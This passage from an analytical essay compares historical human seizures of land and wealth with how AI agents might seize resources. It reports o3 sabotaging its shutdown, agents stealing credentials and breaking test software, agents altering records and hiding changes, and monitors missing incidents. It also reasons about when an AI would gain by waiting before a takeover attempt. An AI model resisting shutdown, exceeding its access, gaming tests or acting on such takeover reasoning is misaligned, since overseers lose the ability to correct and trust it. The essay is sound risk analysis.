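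Only ROME clearly took something it had no reason to take for its task. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the task. The vending models accumulated money, as their task required.

An agent that steals a password to finish an exercise has no further use for passwords once the exercise is over. People who fear an AI takeover worry mostly about agents that want resources for their general usefulness, because these have no such stopping point. But whether an agent has a stopping point depends partly on its task. Maximising a bank balance has no end, so an agent told to do it could seize a great deal while doing exactly what its owner asked.

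### Why the incidents do not give a rate

The rate of incidents depends almost entirely on what we divide the number of incidents by, and the number of times people used the systems is only one possible choice.

| What we count | Incidents or runs | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs of AISI's exercise | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
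| Transcripts flagged in its wider search | 4 | 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in its wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

AISI's figure is a rate, but it applies only to an exercise that asked models to hack, with the filters off and errors in some of the prompts. The rate varied widely by model, from 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 to 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. By contrast, many of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts probably gave the model nothing to take.

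To calculate how often AI systems take resources when they can, we would need to know how many times a system noticed it could take something and left it alone. Nobody counts these. If an agent has the password to a company's cloud account and just does its work, there is no record that it could have used the account to mine cryptocurrency. The list of incidents therefore leaves out the cases where nothing was taken, as a list of famous conquests does.

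The count of incidents is incomplete too. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case. The company found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the incident as not real. AISI has since reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

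Testers could measure how often a system takes a resource by repeatedly leaving one within its reach and counting both the times it takes it and the times it refuses. Anthropic's 80% and 30% are rates of this kind. But they apply to one staged situation, and a system may behave differently when it suspects a test than when it doesn't.

### Why evaluators judge the present risk low

Without a rate, evaluators have relied heavily on what the systems can do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.

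METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training that had made the models well behaved. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

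METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had reached a similar view of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its permission, but could not make it robust against a company trying to shut it down. A rogue deployment would be a seizure of computing power, and a more useful one than ROME's, because the agents could use it to keep operating.

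If the risk is low only because the systems' abilities are limited, their restraint may end as they become more capable, as the English East India Company's did once the Mughal Empire weakened. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research was also low for Anthropic's July models. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic's own report lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

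## Where the comparison between human acquirers and AI breaks down

The East India Company had to pay its soldiers, its officials planned to go home rich, and it depended on taxes that only Bengal's people could produce. An AI might have none of these constraints, and it might have others that no human conqueror faced. Each difference affects how much we can infer from the human evidence about what an AI would do.

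### Whether people's work stays worth having

Takers who needed their victims' work usually taxed them, while the settlers in Tasmania, who needed only pasture, drove the inhabitants out. Comparative advantage gives economists a general reason to think an AI would go on needing people. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less of other things to do it than somebody else would.

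Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, even though she is faster, because doing the return herself would lose her $500 in fees. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them.

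In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, explains that the argument from comparative advantage assumes the worker continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. Europeans also did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

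Suppose an AI gains $5 a day by hiring someone, but could earn $50 a day from the land and energy that keep that person alive. Both sides gain from the job, so trade is possible, but the AI would be $45 a day better off if it took the land and energy and lost the worker. If the seizure cost it $9,000 in weapons, damage and risk, it would recover that in 200 days. Comparative advantage shows that hiring the person is better for the AI than leaving them idle, but not that it is better than taking the resources they live on.

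Salib and Goldstein recognise this and think the outcome depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it gains more by doing the work itself and taking the energy. If it is short of computer chips, which people can live without, it has good reason to hire people for any job that would otherwise use chip time. In the example, if hiring someone frees chip time worth 200 a day to the AI, it will leave that person the land. They also think a more powerful AI is less likely to run short of energy, since it could help build fusion reactors.

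This protection lasts only while the AI can't turn land and energy into more chips. Chip factories use both, and as the AI built more factories, an hour of chip time would become less valuable, and so would human work that saves chip time. People are probably safest from this kind of seizure while AIs are short of machines they can't build quickly.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are less hopeful about human work. In their model, production needs machines and instructions for running them. Once AI can perform every essential task without help, it replaces the people who gave the instructions, and almost all income goes to the owners of computers and robots. (They allow that manual workers might do well for a while if robots are scarce.)

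Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of income shrinks. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total pay would rise by two-thirds. But land and energy would probably also yield far more in such an economy, so people could earn more than ever while their labour was worth less to an AI than the land they lived on.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, not because they are weak. The ant comparison is often used to argue that AIs wouldn't trade with us, but an AI could explain its offers to us. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5. Force can't get this work out of them, since killing them yields only dirt and crumbs. An offer to spare the ants if they left the house would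 also benefit both sides if they could understand it.

This is a good argument against assuming that weak people must be useless. However, ants can do many things people can't, and Grace accepts that AIs may eventually be able to do everything we do. The offer about the house is also close to the one William Henry Harrison made to the Miami when they refused to sell. Communication would save the ants' lives, but they would still lose their home.

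For now, AIs depend on people to build chips and run power stations, which makes a large seizure less attractive. That dependence weakens as machines take over more of this work.

### How long an AI's goals will last

An AI has no natural lifespan, but its developer may plan to replace it. If the chance of replacement is one in twelve each month, the AI has a year left on average. Taxing earned the FDLR more than plunder over any period longer than 3.7 months, so this AI would still tax, though one that expected to lose its position next week would not.

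The fighters in Congo had to be alive to enjoy what they took, but for an AI, the length of its own life may matter less than how long something will keep pursuing its goal. An AI that wants paperclips loses little when its developer replaces it with another that wants paperclips. If the developer instead retrains it to want something else, it keeps running but no longer pursues its old goal. An AI that expects this might have reason to steal money before the retraining and spend it on a factory that would keep making paperclips.

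Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, partly because some models resisted shutdown. They point out that this promise can reassure a model only if the stored copy shares its goals.

They also cite tests in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The models may instead have been responding to a more dramatic story, as some simulated agents seem to do.

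Many AI agents today work on one task and then stop. Such an agent is always in its last round, like the students whose cooperation slipped at the end of the theft experiments. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but the agent will help protect it only if training or monitoring makes it do so. Short tasks therefore remove one ordinary reason for honesty, though they also leave the agent little time to use what it steals.

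### Copies that share a goal

Low farm wages helped Colombia's armed groups because each recruit weighed fighting against picking coffee. An AI that needs helpers can run copies of itself. The copies need no wages, but they use computing power that could be doing paid work. The opportunity cost of raiding therefore depends on what that computing power could earn, and poverty among potential recruits no longer matters.

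Human followers can also refuse to obey. Soldiers in California deserted for the gold fields, and the nawab lost at Plassey partly because his commander held back the army. Copies of an AI that share its goal would have less reason to desert it.

Copies of an AI behave as one agent if they all want the same result and don't care which of them brings it about. If each copy wants money for itself, they are rivals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this second kind of goal with a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it.

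Arbel and colleagues use a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show how this affects punishment. Suppose the police blame Anna for everything. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as one of them is free to pursue their shared aims, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her own property so that nobody can confiscate it. The police would have to punish both of them to deter either.

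In the earlier example, a thief could steal goods worth 100 or earn 40 by trading, and a 20% chance of capture was enough to deter theft. If the penalty instead falls on one AI copy whose loss doesn't set back the copies' shared goal, only the loot is at risk, and the chance of capture has to reach 60% to deter theft.

Copying can also make attempts at seizure less likely but larger. If each of Filan's 200 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of trying to seize property, the chance that at least one would try would be 63%. If the 200 were copies that always decided alike, the chance of any attempt would fall to 0.5%, but all 200 would act together, and police who can handle an occasional thief might not be able to stop them.

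Arbel and colleagues propose that AIs should act through an "A-corp", a registered company that people own and AIs run. The company could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could give helpers narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.

Almost any goal takes resources, especially computing power, so the AIs running an A-corp would have to choose their helpers carefully. A helper with different goals might take the company's assets, and companies that often chose badly would go broke. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the surviving A-corps to have fairly consistent goals. A court could then fine the company without working out which copy did what, and the fine would set back the copies' shared goal.

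This makes good use of instrumental convergence, because an AI that needs resources has something to lose. But an A-corp can't lose more than it owns. Suppose one has assets of 10 and can either trade, which would again bring in 40, or try to steal goods worth 100. Deterring the theft would take about a 55% chance of capture. A group of copies could also run two companies, one to steal and the other to hold the money, as Anna and Betty would.

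Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and capital requirements would discourage AIs from setting up too many companies, and that courts could make human owners pay if they underfunded a company or used it for fraud. They also want the law to require AIs to use A-corps, because some customers would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

An AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to ignore the courts. One reply is that its wealth would at least be visible, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend the legal system that protected their own property. This could restrain an AI that still depended on banks and rented computers, but the threat of confiscation would not deter an AI that could prevent it.

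### Power that grows within months

The balance of strength between the US government and the tribes shifted over decades, but AI is developing much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of the tasks AIs complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would take. This does not measure fighting strength, but a bargain based on what AIs could do would go out of date much sooner than a treaty with a tribe.

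If an AI's power is growing, people have a reason to strike early, because the AI can't easily bind itself not to exploit its later strength. The AI's best choice depends on whether it will hold that power itself. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 100 today and will have a 40% chance in two years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, an attempt in two years has a present value of about 32, compared with 5 for an immediate attempt. The AI does better to wait, so its good behaviour in the meantime is weak evidence of what it will do later.

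The same English company lost to the Mughals in 1686 and won at Plassey in 1757. AI, by contrast, has become more capable largely because developers replace old models with new ones. A model that can't improve itself falls behind its successors, and if they won't share its goals, its best chance to seize anything may be now. Salib and Goldstein want to deny AIs a right to improve themselves, which would keep an AI weaker but also remove one of its reasons to wait.

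### Where an AI's motives come from

Human greed is mixed with pride, fear of poverty and habits learned from others. These can lead people to fight when fighting is unprofitable, or to keep promises that nobody can enforce, as many students did in the theft experiments. An AI's aims come from training, which could in principle make it refuse to steal, however large the reward. But it is hard to get what an AI learns in one situation to carry over to others. Arbel and colleagues compare the AI to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but still thinks it may do so in the bedroom.

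Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) tested several kinds of training. Training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas much like those in an existing misconduct test reduced its misconduct on that test, but did not improve its results on separate audits it had not been trained for. The researchers considered this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much. Two other kinds of training material had broader benefits: documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably.

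*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why examples of good conduct may not be enough. The researchers first trained models on documents discussing a "Model Spec", which describes how a model is supposed to behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on which Spec the documents had discussed. With a suitable Spec, the method also substantially reduced misconduct.

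The same honest behaviour can therefore come from different principles. For example, one model might learn never to take what belongs to someone else, while another learns never to take what its user would mind losing. Both would refuse to rob the user, but only the first would refuse to rob a stranger on the user's behalf. The difference matters because the agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were mostly trying to complete tasks people had given them.

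Reducing one kind of misconduct can also leave others in place. After Anthropic reported much better results on its original blackmail tests, researchers writing on its Alignment Science Blog explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and concealing a change to a program. These acts are not theft, but an agent would need to do similar things to hide a theft.

The norms an AI learns in training could make seizure much rarer than it is among people, or they could fail in the unfamiliar situations where a large seizure would be possible. We can't infer which to expect from the experiments with students, because the students acquired their scruples differently.

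### Goals that leave little to gain

A trading company can always use more profit, but an AI's goal might be easy to satisfy. If it needs 100 units of electricity and can afford 120, it gains nothing by stealing more. Mythos 5, for example, stopped looking for money once it found a free email service. An AI with a limited goal may still steal if it can't afford what it needs, or if it cares about nothing else and extra resources would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

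Yudkowsky doubts that developers would be content with easygoing AIs. He says that if one escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs on hard problems makes them tenacious. In a 2024 hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test's software, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the hidden text o1 was looking for. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to work for it.

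The point about developers is persuasive for the industry as a whole, since making one AI contented does not make the next one contented. But o1 succeeded by persisting towards a limited goal, and once it had the hidden text it needed nothing more for that task. Customers will pay for an agent that works hard and then stops. A lazy AI might also decide against building an ambitious helper because the helper could turn on it, which is why Gans's paperclip maker decided against building one.

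Yudkowsky disputes the hope that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much energy elsewhere. According to MIRI's essay, Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that share to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily give you.

This is right if the AI cares nothing for people, but the same figure implies that even slight concern would be enough for it to spare Earth. An AI that could use all of the Sun's light, and valued human survival as much as a billionth of that light, would leave Earth its share. It would have to care much more early on, while it was still confined to Earth and the planet's resources were a large part of everything it could reach.

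### Findings that need a human taker

Some of the findings about humans should apply to anything that pursues a goal and responds to gains and losses, but others depend on people having livelihoods, consciences and ambitions of their own.

| Finding about people | What the taker must be like | What changes for an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely punishment deters theft | Goal-directed, and able to judge the odds | The penalty has to set back the goal that its copies share |
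| Takers are more likely to buy from holders who can fight back | Goal-directed | The balance of strength may shift within months |
| Groups that expect to lose control plunder | Goal-directed | What counts is how long its goals will have something pursuing them |
| Takers spare people whose work they need | Goal-directed, and dependent on that work | The protection weakens as machines take over the work |
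| Low wages help armed groups recruit | A group of people who each need a living | The value of computing time replaces the wage |
| Promises reduce theft even if nobody enforces them | Someone with scruples | It depends on what training instilled |
| Distant officials enrich themselves at their employer's expense | Someone with private ambitions | Copies that share one goal may not do this, but AIs with different goals might |

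The findings that require a goal-directed taker, but not a human one, also assume that it judges its situation reasonably well. Current AI systems don't always do so. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. But a penalty may not deter an agent that keeps concluding its surroundings are simulated, as Mythos 5 does.
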